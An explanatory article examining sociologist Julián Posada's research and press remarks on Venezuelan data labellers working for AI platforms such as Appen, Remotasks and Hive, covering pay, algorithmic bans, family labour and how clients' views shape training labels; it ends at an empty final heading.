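# Julián Posada in the press: what he has said about the workers who label data for AI

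## Who is Julián Posada, and what research does he speak from?

Julián Posada is a sociologist and information scientist at Yale University who studies data work, the human labour of producing, labelling and checking the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. Most of the workers he has interviewed are Venezuelans who worked from home for foreign websites that pay by the task. Journalists come to him because few other scholars have spoken to these workers at length. The companies do not disclose the size or make-up of their workforces, and Posada, a native Spanish speaker, could interview the workers in their own language. The Economist, WIRED and MIT Technology Review have all featured his research, according to Data & Society's *We all do data work when we interact with AI* (2025). *Uninvited Protagonists*, by other researchers, also focuses on Venezuela and combines a survey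 with interviews of Spanish-speaking data workers. But the field is small, and *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) lists earlier studies of only three countries in the region (Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela). Posada co-wrote work on two of them.

### How a street image becomes training data

Developers train self-driving cars to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post using images that people have already marked up. This work is called data labelling, or annotation, and is the most common kind of data work. In 2018 the design scholar Florian Schmidt studied how carmakers buy it. He explains in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019) that a developer films traffic and sends stills from the video to an outside firm, because labelling them in-house would cost too much. Schmidt could not confirm which carmakers used which firms, since all sides treat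 this as a trade secret. Many of the images, though, came from streets near the headquarters of car manufacturers in southern Germany.

The outside firm is often a data-work platform, a website that passes clients' tasks to workers. Several of these firms use one name for clients and another for workers. Scale AI sells labelled data to developers and finds the labellers through a separate site, Remotasks; Hive does the same through Hive Micro. Appen, an older Australian company, started as a general marketplace for small online tasks before moving towards AI training data. Workers often don't know who ordered a task. Most of the Venezuelans in Posada's research did not know whom they were working for, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

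Along with the image, the worker receives a list of labels and a set of instructions. Miceli and Posada collected many such documents for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). (A *dispositif*, in Michel Foucault's sense, is a network of texts, practices and objects through which power works.) The list for a single road could include dozens of labels, with "police car" and "ambulance" as separate kinds of car. The category "mail truck" covered only US Postal Service vehicles. One client at first provided a label only for pedestrians who were sitting, and later had to add one for those lying down.

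Posada's 2022 paper, *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, reports that workers must pass an unpaid qualifying exam before they can label images for pay, and that one platform also requires unpaid training. The simpler kind of labelling involves drawing a box around each object. In semantic segmentation, which is more exacting, the worker assigns a label to every pixel. This takes around an hour according to Posada and up to two according to Schmidt.

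At the next step, the reviewer is usually software, which mixes in images the client has already labelled and compares the answers. Workers whose answers differ from the client's lose access to the task and, in worse cases, their account and any money still in it, with no explanation or right of appeal. This is algorithmic management, in which software does a supervisor's job. Human reviewers are more common at business process outsourcing companies, which employ people on site to do similar labelling under ordinary managers.

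If the work passes, the platform credits a digital wallet such as PayPal or Airtm, in US dollars or in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A Venezuelan worker then sells the balance to a local broker for bolívares. In *Deeply Embedded Wages*, Posada (2024) traced this chain and found that fees often reduced what workers received. Pay ranged from 30 cents per thousand tasks to a few dollars for one task. The platforms treat workers as website users or independent contractors, so the workers have none of the rights that come with employment.

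### From delivery apps to Venezuela

Posada took a master's degree in sociology in France and then worked there on a research project about how delivery apps were changing restaurants. He turned to AI around 2018, when universities, companies and international bodies were publishing principles for its ethical use. In a podcast interview, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), he recalled being upset that these documents rarely mentioned labour, and that those that did treated it as a matter for the future. His doctoral project at the University of Toronto treated labour as a present concern. Its abstract, *The Ghost Workers of Artificial Intelligence*, begins "Artificial intelligence does not exist", by which Posada meant that no machine was yet capable of judgement and that the systems on sale relied heavily on outsourced human work.

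Schmidt pointed Posada to Venezuela. The newer platforms kept clients and workers on separate websites, so anyone could look up which countries the visitors to the workers' site came from and tell roughly where the workers were. Schmidt did this with Alexa, a traffic-ranking service that Amazon then ran. The large numbers from Venezuela were harder to explain than they would have been from India or the Philippines, which both have big outsourcing industries. Schmidt estimated that hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans had joined the platforms in 2018, and that they made up 75 per cent of the workforce on some new ones. Posada told Hendrix that he heard Schmidt present the traffic figures at a conference in Paris and decided to write his dissertation on the subject, because hardly anyone was studying data work in Latin America and he spoke Spanish. He won money for fieldwork in the region,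 but the pandemic closed the borders and he did all of it online.

According to the biography in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, he was finishing the doctorate in 2022 and due to join Yale that summer, first as a postdoctoral associate and later as an assistant professor. He also holds a Just Tech Fellowship from the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. He plans to produce a book and a policy report and to hold organising workshops with workers and their organisations, according to the project description in Just Tech's *Julian Posada*. The workshops are relevant to his press quotes because Posada openly wants to help the workers he studies to organise.

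### What he collected, and what it can support

Posada's research is based mainly on 38 interviews, which he held in Spanish between February and August 2021. To find participants, he asked the moderators of eleven open groups on Facebook, Discord, WhatsApp and Reddit for permission to post a call, then asked those who answered to introduce colleagues. Most of the interviewees were Venezuelans living in Venezuela; two had moved to Colombia. He asked about their work, the people they relied on and their access to public services. In November 2022, he spoke to four of them again about digital currencies.

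Besides conducting the interviews, Posada analysed traffic to 93 platforms in the summer of 2020. He found that demand came mainly from rich countries and labour mainly from poorer ones, with Venezuela second only to the United States in visits to the workers' sites. He and the sociologist Milagros Miceli also analysed 210 instruction documents, some from the platforms in Venezuela and some from an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. For the same study, they interviewed managers and clients as well as workers, and for the Venezuelan part they signed up to the platforms and completed tasks themselves.

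Posada's publications differ on how many platforms his research covers. *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America* (2021) and a conference paper from that October, *Disembeddedness in Machine Learning Data Work*, both refer to workers on four. From 2022 the number is three, under the invented names Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, and the publisher's description of his book, *Platform Extractivism*, also gives three. The reason is unclear. The first paper is a two-page summary for a doctoral consortium, dated April 2021, when he was still interviewing, so he may have dropped a platform later. Or he may have changed how he counted. Miceli and Posada describe a labelling site, "Tasker", that belonged to a search-engine company and recruited its workers through Clickrating, so Tasker and Clickrating could be counted as one platform or two.

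The invented names also make it harder to connect his papers with what he tells reporters about particular companies. But *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an extract from the book's first chapter, names Hive and Remotasks. A couple described in the 2022 paper as Workerhub workers are described in the extract as working on Hive.

Research like this is good evidence of how the work runs and what it is like to live on. Workers on all three platforms faced the same hidden checks and unexplained bans. The threats are in writing, so readers do not have to rely on anyone's memory of them. One set of instructions warned that those giving "low quality responses will be banned and not paid".

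The interviews are a less reliable guide to average pay, because the 38 interviewees belonged to online groups, or knew someone who did, and were not a random sample. Posada writes that his method limits how far the findings generalise. Most of his interviewees said that platform work brought in most or all of their household's income. Later he and two colleagues obtained Remotasks' own records of hours, bonuses and payments for every worker in a special Venezuelan programme that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro report that over time a few people came to do most of the work, while the majority gave it only limited hours. The interviews therefore probably over-represent the people who depended on the platforms most. The payment records are a much better source on earnings, though they cover only one programme on one platform,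 and that programme offered better terms than usual.

No one can work out the size of the workforce from his data either. Some workers held several accounts, and some families shared one, so even the platforms may not know how many people work for them. Web traffic doesn't solve this problem, because it measures visits, not people.

Comparing countries is just as difficult. The Argentine part of the research covers an outsourcing company with managers and an office, so any contrast with Venezuela mixes the effect of the country with that of the employer. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* leaves open whether Argentina, which has its own economic crisis, would follow the Venezuelan pattern.

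The interviews also date from 2021, before the boom in chatbots, when these workers were labelling images for driverless cars, sorting products for online shops and flagging obscene or hateful posts. By July 2025 commentators were arguing over whether cheap labelling of this sort still had a future. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) disputed an essay's claim that it was ending. Whatever the interviews establish about the pandemic years, they cannot settle that argument, and Posada needs other evidence when he describes data work today.

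### Coloniality and platform extractivism

Two terms from Latin American thought recur in Posada's public statements. One is coloniality, which means the inequalities of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. For example, a country can be independent for two centuries and still supply cheap labour to richer countries, on terms and in categories that those countries set. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, trace the idea to Aníbal Quijano and apply it to AI.

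Posada's 2021 paper applies the idea to data work in three steps, with uneven support. First, he argues that the old division of labour persists, with clients in rich countries and workers in poor ones. His traffic data support this fairly directly. Second, he argues that platforms make workers reproduce the clients' view of the world. The best evidence for this is the instruction documents. One task required workers to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" or "Ambiguous", a scheme that made little sense to many of the Latin Americans who had to apply it. A worker named Gonzalo complained that a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. Third, he argues that ideas from the Global North, such as the "entrepreneur" and the "freelancer", make the arrangement look legitimate. This is more an interpretation of the evidence than a finding,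 and he has little room to defend it in two pages.

Posada uses his own term, "platform extractivism", to describe how platforms capture value from workers by exploiting economic instability. The term builds on "extractivism", which Latin American scholars use to describe unsustainable systems that take resources out of a region and deplete life there. Posada used the concept of extractivism in a May 2025 keynote for Data & Society that drew on his Venezuelan interviews, and again that October in a conference panel (Grohmann, Hidalgo Cordero and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Labor desde Latin America*). "Platform extractivism" is the title of his 2026 book.

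The special programme at Remotasks is a useful test of the term. Its parent company, Scale AI, sought workers in one country while it was collapsing, which fits the definition well. The company also offered them training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage, and the workforce grew steadily through 2020. Conditions then worsened, workers gradually left, and the programme closed in April 2021.

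## What has he told reporters about Venezuelan data labellers?

Posada's most prominent press quotations are in MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), which Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported while he was a doctoral student. It was the second part of the magazine's series on AI colonialism, the claim that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns of taking labour and resources. The article follows Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who trained as an oil and gas engineer, moved to Colombia and labels data for Appen from a flat outside Medellín. The reporters also read Scale AI's training materials, gained access to Scale's Discord server for its Venezuelan workers, collected screenshots of pay disputes, and opened a Remotasks account in Venezuela to try the work. Most of the evidence is therefore independent of Posada, so readers can check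 what he says against it.

Several of the 2022 article's most striking claims come from people other than Posada. Schmidt, for example, estimated that 200,000 Venezuelans had registered for Hive Micro and Mighty AI's Spare5 by mid-2018, making up 75 per cent of each workforce. In April 2025 Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, applied that percentage to "companies like Mighty AI and Scale AI" in 2018, but according to the 2022 article, Scale didn't follow its competitors into Venezuela until 2019.

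Hao and Hernández credit the colonial comparison to "a growing chorus of experts", not to Posada. The series' introductory essay, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, credits "an increasing number of scholars" and adds that saying the industry is repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas. Posada had published his own argument about coloniality a year earlier, so he probably agreed with much of this. But his quoted remarks are about narrower topics: who sets the terms of the work, how families organised themselves around it, and where the platforms might go next.

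### "They make the rules of the game"

Posada told the magazine that there were "huge power imbalances" between platforms and workers. "Platforms decide how things are done," he said. "They make the rules of the game."

Fuentes's working life fits this description. Appen decided which tasks reached her and when, and a good one could disappear within seconds. She kept an alarm running at night to wake her for new work, and after missing a $100 task while out walking, she walked only on weekends. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, below the $10 minimum for withdrawals, but occasionally she made $300 in a few hours. Appen once suspended her account for "dishonest answers". Customer service accepted that this was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months before the company restored it.

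Scale changed its terms just as freely. In Remotasks Plus, its special programme for Venezuelans, it stopped paying for hours beyond 60 a week, then cut bonuses at the start of 2021. It closed the programme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment. When annotators in North Africa fought a pay cut on a later project, the company threatened to ban anyone who engaged in "revolutions and protests".

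Posada's research also offers an explanation of why nobody stopped the platforms. In *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, he argues that they had "almost total control" because they paid no taxes in Venezuela and were not bound by labour regulation there. The only outside limits were their contracts with clients and digital-wallet companies. He quotes Mario, a worker in an hourly paid programme at "Tasksource", who asked one morning about hours missing from his record and found that evening that he had been thrown out of the group. Tasksource's hourly programme, company-run Discord channel and payments through Airtm all match those of Remotasks.

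Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, told MIT Technology Review much the same story about Remotasks Plus. He said Scale removed him for being too vocal about lower pay and heavier workloads. Matt Park, Scale's senior vice president of operations, replied that the company investigates all complaints and may revoke access for reasons such as "consistent low performance or committing fraud or spam". Outsiders can't settle such cases, and part of Posada's complaint is that a worker who gets no reason for a ban has nothing to show a reporter.

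Workers find ways around the rules. Fuentes belongs to a group whose members send one another links to tasks, so they can claim work that Appen never offered them. Posada's interviewees on another platform paid $3 to $5 a month to join private groups that shared instructions in Spanish and ran bots to catch new tasks. *Uninvited Protagonists* likewise found Venezuelan data workers adapting and, to a lesser extent, resisting, with help from relatives, friends and online contacts. But open confrontation was rare. Some Tasksource workers used Facebook to propose a strike, but Posada reports that nothing came of it because they depended so heavily on Tasksource.

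Appen disputed that it was indifferent to its workers. Christina Golden, a spokesperson, said it paid above the minimum wage and closed accounts to stop fraud, such as workers using software to appear to be in richer countries. It had also dropped a system of account levels that had left newcomers with almost no work. Wilson Pang, its chief technology officer, said it adjusted pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lived. Pang's reply partly supports Posada, since it confirms that the platform sets pay and that a Venezuelan address can lower it. Park said Scale set pay by project, not by location.

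Fuentes is grateful to Appen. "I've survived because of this platform," she told the reporters. She had turned to it full time after an acute diabetes diagnosis, when it paid about as much as her call-centre job and let her rest at home. For a while she averaged $70 a week. Her gratitude is good evidence that the work helped her, and an account of data labelling that omits this is incomplete, but it doesn't refute Posada's point about power. She also hoped that within four or five years Appen would become "a more traditional employer", one that recognised that its workers get sick and need health care. Golden replied that Appen empathised with her situation and was working to improve its processes.

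### Five cents an hour, or ninety

Hernández, the reporter based in Venezuela, spent two hours on the Remotasks account. She completed a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each and earned 11 cents, or 5.5 cents an hour. The article doesn't explain why she earned less than 20 cents. Park said workers in Venezuela earned an average of a little more than 90 cents an hour, over sixteen times as much.

Both figures can be accurate. Hernández was a beginner, reading pages of technical instructions for the first time, and part of her two hours went on the tutorial. A regular worker no longer loses that time and may qualify for better tasks. The average also depends on who works the most hours, so a small group of regulars can largely determine it. In an invented example, ten newcomers try the site for two hours each at 5.5 cents an hour, while ten regulars work 40 hours each at 95 cents an hour. Together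 they earn $381.10 in 420 hours, an average of just under 91 cents an hour, even though half of them made 11 cents each and left.

It is unclear from Park's published reply whether his average counts time spent on training, waiting or rejected work. If it doesn't, 90 cents is the rate for paid time only, and a worker would earn less per hour over a whole day. In 2026, Posada gave a figure between the two, saying that pay during the pandemic was as little as 50 cents an hour.

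Even low rates could beat local wages. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) quotes a Venezuelan labeller who received between 50 cents and a dollar per task and could earn a month's salary, then about $30, in a day. A 40-hour week would have paid about $36 at Scale's average rate and $2.20 at Hernández's. Workers who got past the beginner's stage therefore had a strong reason to stay and keep quiet, however arbitrary the platform was.

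### Families at shared computers

Posada also told MIT Technology Review that platform work became the full-time focus of many families. The article then describes parents and children taking turns on one computer, and women doing the household chores so that men could work around the clock. It doesn't profile such a family. Fuentes lives with five relatives, but she is the one who labels data, while her mother runs a hair salon from the kitchen. The evidence for the claim about families is in Posada's interviews.

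In *Embedded Reproduction*, Posada argues that when laws, communities and other institutions place almost no constraints on a market, its risks fall on workers' families and neighbours, whose unpaid help then keeps labour available to AI companies. "Reproduction" in the title means social reproduction, the cooking, cleaning and care that keep people able to work. "Embedded" refers to how far institutions constrain a market.

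One couple in the paper, María and Rogelio, had four children, two of them adults. Everyone except the youngest worked for the same platform, using two computers. María said she and her husband worked "full time" and the children filled in when their parents were resting or cooking lunch. She didn't want the children working full time. In another household, Alcides avoided labelling pornographic images because his younger siblings were at home, and the family had sometimes hidden its computers from them.

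The paper supports the magazine's point about women, but it also shows that some of the labellers were women. Most of the people who ran these homes without labelling data were women, and they supported both male and female labellers. One worker's mother-in-law cooked every meal and looked after his children from Monday to Friday. María was labelling full time herself, and a worker named Olivia left most of the housework to her aunt.

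Workers also had help from outside the home. Many used laptops that the Venezuelan government had given to schoolchildren and teachers before the crisis, and some neighbourhoods ran their own pumps to fill household wells. Posada sees this as a sign that AI's demand for cheap labour is unsustainable, but he acknowledges that much of the help was not specific to data work. A grandmother would still cook, and a neighbour would still run the pump, even if nobody in the street labelled images. The paper shows that platforms benefited from this support, but it shows less clearly how much they added to the burden.

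In *Underage Workers Are Training AI*, published in WIRED a year later, Rowe (2023) reported on teenagers, mostly in Pakistan, who had joined platforms that require workers to be over 18. Posada told WIRED that he had met workers in Venezuela who also joined as minors. One said he had passed a face-recognition check by holding the phone up to his grandmother's face. Posada also described a family of six, with children as young as 13, who said they all shared one account and kept two people at the computers at a time. "Their backs would hurt," he said, so the parents would take a break and "the kids would fill in".

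This sounds very much like María's family, including the two computers and the sore backs. If it is the same family, the paper gives more precise details. Two of the four children were adults and the youngest did not work, so the household had one underage worker. That still breaks the platforms' rules. But this is one case of a child covering for tired parents, and it isn't evidence of how common child labour is on these sites. The closest thing to a count in the WIRED article is a survey that one Pakistani worker ran in a Telegram group, in which about a fifth of 96 respondents said they were under 18.

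His other remarks to WIRED are more general. He used the phrase "the deterritorialization of the internet" for the distance between workers and the technology companies they ultimately serve, which the article connects to whole workforces being invisible and subject to different rules, or none. He also commented on services that pay people to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. He said the exact purpose of these services was a mystery to academics, but he could "confirm" that many companies, including Google's reCaptcha, used them to train AI models. This is the weakest of his press statements on data labelling, because the article gives no evidence for it and the three platforms in his 2022 paper did other kinds of work.

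### "If not Venezuela, then somewhere else"

"Platforms can move," Posada said near the end of the 2022 investigation. "If not the Philippines, then Venezuela. If not Venezuela, then somewhere else." The reporters paraphrased him as saying that conditions would not improve without coordinated international advocacy and regulation to limit how low the industry could go. The reasoning is that a country acting alone could lose the work to a poorer or less demanding one.

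Schmidt made a similar forecast in the same article. He said Venezuela had combined poverty with good infrastructure, and that another country would probably take its place as crises moved around. Scale's history partly supported both men's forecasts. It had first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya, then recruited aggressively in Venezuela, and by 2022 was running online boot camps across Asia, Africa and Latin America. MIT Technology Review also cited web-traffic data showing that Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was falling. But a country's share can fall just because logins from other countries are growing, so this is better evidence that Scale was expanding elsewhere than that it was leaving Venezuela.

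Posada's research helps explain why leaving would be cheap for a platform. The workers were not employees and supplied their own computers, electricity and internet connections, so a platform had little to shut down and no redundancy pay to cover.

Later events in Africa bore this out. In March 2024 Remotasks emailed its Kenyan workers to say it was ending operations there. The email, quoted by Wanga (2024) in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, gave 8 March as the effective date and no specific reason. Gold, summarising a Rest of World report for Computerworld, wrote that Remotasks had also shut down in Nigeria and Pakistan and blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including Thailand. Many workers found out when they tried to log in. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, a collection of interviews by a former Remotasks worker,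 reports that thousands of accounts were closed in African countries.

It is much less clear that the company left in search of cheaper labour. A spokesperson blamed the 2024 shutdowns on "enhanced security protocols". AFP (2025) reported on Kenyan labellers who said Remotasks had cut them off without paying what it owed. Its parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaches of its internal rules and had paid for all completed tasks. The explanations differ, and workers have reason to doubt them, but neither the company nor its critics has shown that the same tasks went to a cheaper country.

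Some evidence of competition between countries comes from the Philippines. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, quotes a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which Filipino workers said that pay had plunged in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. On some projects it fell from $10 a task to less than one cent. The dates don't fit Venezuela well, because Scale had been recruiting there since 2019 and closed its special programme in April 2021. The fall in pay is consistent with Posada's argument, but it doesn't prove that workers in one country undercut those in another.

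By 2025, generative AI had become another prominent threat to Venezuelan data workers. Workers and researchers told Rest of World that data jobs had become scarce and poorly paid with its rise. Fuentes was still on Appen, competing with thousands of others for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents. "Every year, there have been fewer tasks," she says in a passage that *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025) reproduces. By that October she was working for five platforms, according to AFP. "We're like ghosts," she said. Posada had warned in 2022 that the work could go to people elsewhere, but in that article he didn't mention that software might take some of it. A Venezuelan worker who has no tasks can't tell whether they went to other people or to software.

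The industry stays in a country after one company leaves. Koebler (2026) found in *AI Is African Intelligence* that Kenyans were still doing underpaid AI training and content moderation two years after Remotasks left. Some were organising through the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group. When AFP reported on the group, it had 800 members and was preparing a code of conduct for the big platforms.

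Posada's case for international regulation therefore still rests mostly on the platforms' ability to leave. AFP reported that Kenya had no law on data annotation, so Remotasks wasn't escaping one when it withdrew. Its withdrawal shows that a platform can leave even without such a law, but not whether a national law would drive platforms away.

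## What does he argue in talks, podcasts and interviews?

Posada's essays, talks and longer interviews give a fuller picture of his views than news stories, where reporters have usually quoted him in a sentence or two. As a doctoral student, he wrote two essays for general readers in 2021 and gave a recorded talk in March 2022. After joining Yale, he gave the Data & Society keynote in May 2025, appeared on the US news programme Democracy Now! in August 2026, and was Hendrix's guest on the Tech Policy Press podcast that November. His main claim has changed little since 2021. He thinks AI companies depend on people who can't risk arguing with them, and that this is bad for the data as well as for the workers.

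### Ethics without the workers

One of Posada's first publications was a reply to AI principles that left out labour or treated it as a future issue. He told Hendrix that it was titled "The Future Work is Here" because AI already depended on workers. He named Antonio Casilli, Mary L. Gray and Lilly Irani as pioneers in studying these workers, so the people drafting the principles had research to draw on. He also traced his ideas about workers' struggles to his father, a factory worker and cooperative member in Cali, Colombia.

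Posada had made the argument in *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, an essay that the AI Now Institute, a US research group, published in September 2021. He wrote that scholars and policymakers had debated principles for years without asking the people AI would affect most. "Ethics from below" would start with those people, including the workers who label the data.

His best example is a task to label objects inside people's homes. The camera seemed to be at floor level, and some pictures showed people undressing. A worker named Roberto doubted that the residents had consented, but he never asked, because "you can risk being expelled for anything". On a platform forum, other workers wondered what the pictures were for. One guessed that the residents knew a robot could take pictures but not that humans would look at them. A moderator then told the group not to make the project public. Elsewhere,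 an introductory post for people labelling data for a major technology company advised anyone worried about illegal content to "drop your morals at the door".

These workers had spotted a privacy problem that a committee writing principles could easily have missed, and they had nobody to report it to. The example supports Posada's view that data workers know things the ethics debate needs, regardless of exactly how many documents left them out.

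### "The algorithm here is the manager"

Posada said on Democracy Now! on 27 August 2026 that, from the worker's perspective, "you would just see the tasks" and that "the algorithm here is the manager."

According to his research, a worker who logs in sees the tasks that the platform offers to accounts in the worker's country. Carolina, who worked for Clickrating, looked for the best-paid tasks but said the platform restricted which ones people in Venezuela could do. On Workerhub, a bar across the top of the screen showed workers their accuracy score, earnings and time per task, but not what the labels were for.

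Miceli and Posada found two other automatic checks on all three Venezuelan platforms, besides the hidden comparison with the client's own labels. One showed workers an item they had already labelled and treated a different answer as spam. The other compared different workers' answers and took the most common one as correct. The evidence for the second is a little weaker, because it comes from interviews and from earlier observations of Amazon Mechanical Turk, which was outside the study.

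Platforms could ban workers just as they were getting good at the job. Juan, one of the workers in the AI Now essay, earned less than $10 a week at first, but with practice he reached $40, and once $70. Then the platform banned him and refused to pay him for two weeks' work, and he never learned why. A Juan in the 2022 paper, probably the same man, opened a second account with the same email address, worked for another week and lost that money too. Workers also can't withdraw their earnings until they reach a minimum of $5 to $12, so they risk losing smaller amounts if they are banned. Miceli and Posada call this "institutionalized wage theft".

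Posada's phrase leaves out some people, though. Clients write the instructions, and someone at the platform decides what happens to a worker with a low score. Human moderators ran the Discord server from which Roberto was expelled. Roberto, who is Black, had asked for help because the platform's facial recognition could not verify his identity. Tasksource hired Latin American coaches to teach its unpaid, week-long courses. Software does most of the daily supervision, but people set its rules and could review its decisions if the platforms let workers appeal.

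Posada also said on Democracy Now! that pay during the pandemic went as low as 50 cents an hour, which may have been fairly normal. Miceli and Posada report earnings of $15 to $60 a week, with an average of around $20, or 50 cents an hour over a 40-hour week. Melba, a pensioner in the AI Now essay who started work at four in the morning, earned $15 to $20 a week working full time. The comparison is rough because hours varied and families sometimes shared the work.

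### What a crisis is worth to a platform

Posada's second essay, "Family Units", appeared in an issue of the technology magazine Logic dated 25 December 2021. The guest editor, Abdurahman (2021), introduced the essay in *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored* as an account of labour hidden beneath simple user interfaces and promises of automation. In a passage reproduced in jboy's post *Family Units*, Posada argued that Venezuela's crisis, the pandemic and remote schooling had "turned out to be productive" for platforms, their clients and their investors.

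Posada opens his book by showing how this happened to one family. María and Rogelio, whose shared computers featured in his earlier research, had left Venezuela for Bogotá. María, who had trained as an administrative technician, worked in a nail salon there, and Rogelio, a computer science teacher, sold goods on the street. The pandemic ended both jobs. They feared that the government would expropriate their house in Venezuela, so they went back, spending several harrowing days in a state reception centre on the way.

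A friend told them about Hive and Remotasks. Setting up accounts took effort, so the parents looked for other income first, but their 13-year-old son opened a Hive account and labelled street images on an old school laptop. He eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio then joined, made just over $2 on his first day and moved it to PayPal to check that it was real. Soon the children were labelling roads, María was identifying supermarket products and Rogelio was labelling warehouse items.

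Their best day came in December 2020, when they earned $20. They had found a better-paid task called "Beast Mode", labelling objects in apartments filmed from ground level. It sounds very like the task that disturbed Roberto. Workers told Posada that Venezuela's minimum wage was about $1 a month in March 2021, so the family had earned roughly twenty months' minimum wage in a day.

In early 2021 there were still tasks, but the pay fell sharply. Beast Mode disappeared from Hive, and Remotasks ended its hourly programme. By the time Posada interviewed the workers that summer, they were earning less on Hive than the $5 a week they needed to withdraw anything. They were grateful for what they had earned, but said the situation had become unsustainable and were looking for other ways to support themselves.

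The story is good evidence that a crisis can supply a platform with workers it would otherwise struggle to find. A teacher and a technician were willing to start for a couple of dollars, and their children could help because schools were closed. The platform could then cut pay without giving them any say. It is less clear who gained from the cut, because a family's earnings don't show whether Hive kept more of the clients' money or the clients paid less.

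Posada also connects the family to the generative AI boom that followed, describing their work as part of the data infrastructure behind contemporary AI. This is broadly true, but labels for roads and supermarket shelves are very different from the text used to train a chatbot. The family's experience is a better example of how the industry finds workers than of how ChatGPT was built.

### Whose answer counts as correct?

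In his March 2022 talk, Posada turned from the workers' pay to their judgement. The abstract of *Julian Posada, The Coloniality Of Data Work For Machine Learning* (2022) describes datasets "generated exclusively by clients, with their worldviews encoded in algorithms through training". So he thinks the inequality between clients and workers ends up in the AI system.

Most of his evidence comes from the instruction documents he studied with Miceli, and from their interviews with 41 data workers, six managers and eight machine learning practitioners who ordered data. One of the practitioners, an engineer in Germany called Dean, summed up the clients' view: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Cecilia, who worked for Tasksource, said her trainers told her to "think like a machine and not like a human".

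This makes sense when an image has a clear answer. Cecilia gave the example of a labeller marking a police car as an ordinary car, which could lead a self-driving car to make a dangerous mistake. A developer needs thousands of people to label police cars the same way, and a worker's personal view of what counts as one has little value.

Other tasks have no such answer, or the client's answer is questionable. Miceli and Posada found a meme showing several figures in kippahs inside an oven, which they considered clearly antisemitic. The client had told workers not to label that kind of content as racist. In another task, workers had to decide whether a social media post was "building awareness", which covered only information about a brand, product or similar object, not posts mainly about the writer's own life. In cases like these, "accuracy" measures how well a worker predicts the client's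 opinion.

"Exclusively" is still too strong, because workers made many of the judgements even though clients had the final say. Clickrating let workers comment on some tasks, and staff at the Argentine outsourcing company once devised their own labels for vehicles, though they had to avoid local idioms to suit the client. Gonzalo, the worker who objected to a client's definition of hate speech, said the examples in the instructions were so basic that workers had to interpret the real posts themselves.

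The platforms' use of majority answers creates a further problem. Agreement is useful evidence when people reach the same answer independently, but Venezuelan workers shared guides in Spanish, partly so that nobody would stray from the majority and lose accuracy points. This was a sensible response to the threat of a ban, but if five people follow the same guide, their matching answers may reflect only its author's opinion.

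In *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), Posada and seven co-authors take this argument beyond Venezuela. They searched papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, narrowed 30,897 records to 346 papers, and grouped their findings on how researchers choose annotators and combine their answers. They conclude that developers too often treat disagreement as error. For example, if five people judge whether a post is hateful, and the only member of the targeted group says yes while the other four say no, a majority vote records the post as harmless and the dissenting answer disappears from the data.

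The review cites an experiment in which changing the mix of annotators altered 14 per cent of decisions about toxic content, which would be a lot of decisions on a large social network. It also describes poorly paid workers guessing "what the requester wants" because they might otherwise lose their pay, which closely matches what Posada says in interviews. More recently, according to the review, workers have increasingly been checking labels suggested by a model, and they tend to accept plausible ones because disagreeing takes more effort.

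The review gathers other researchers' evidence and was not designed to measure how often majority voting does harm. It also isn't independent support for Posada, since he helped write it. The reviewers themselves used a form of majority voting, passing a paper to the next stage if two of three agreed. That is a reasonable way to sort thousands of abstracts, but the case against majority voting is much stronger for hate speech, where the people outvoted may be the ones who understand the insult.

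### Is everyone a data worker?

"We all do data work when we interact with AI," Posada said at the May 2025 keynote in New York, at the launch of an online workshop on generative AI and labour. Data & Society, which published the quotation, reports that he and the researcher Aiha Nguyen also discussed how to redefine who counts as a data worker.

The wide definition was not entirely new. In 2022 Miceli and Posada wrote that users, developers and outsourced workers all do data work, and gave the example of internet users answering reCAPTCHA tests. But they then used the term only for outsourced labour, a limit the keynote removed.

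The wider term helps an audience see that AI companies get useful data from many people they don't pay. Someone who picks out the traffic lights in a captcha, for example, is doing much the same thing as a paid labeller, but may never have thought of it as producing anything. In his keynote, Posada described AI as extracting community knowledge and resources as well as labour. The keynote's reading list included an article on the fashion for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

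But "all" hides the differences that matter most in his own research. Someone annoyed with a chatbot can close it, but Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no other income, so losing her account could have put her life at risk. A user may want to know what a company does with a conversation, and an artist may object that nobody asked permission to copy a style, while a data worker needs pay and some protection from arbitrary bans. Also, not every conversation with an AI becomes training data.

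Definitions also affect the numbers. Casilli, whom Posada calls his mentor, estimated in a companion interview on Democracy Now! that more than 160 million people worldwide are involved in data work. Counting everyone who interacts with AI would make the total far higher, but a much worse guide to how many people depend on the work for a living. The wide definition is good for explaining where data comes from, but the narrower one from 2022 is more useful for deciding who needs labour rights.

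### Would the workers be better off without the platforms?

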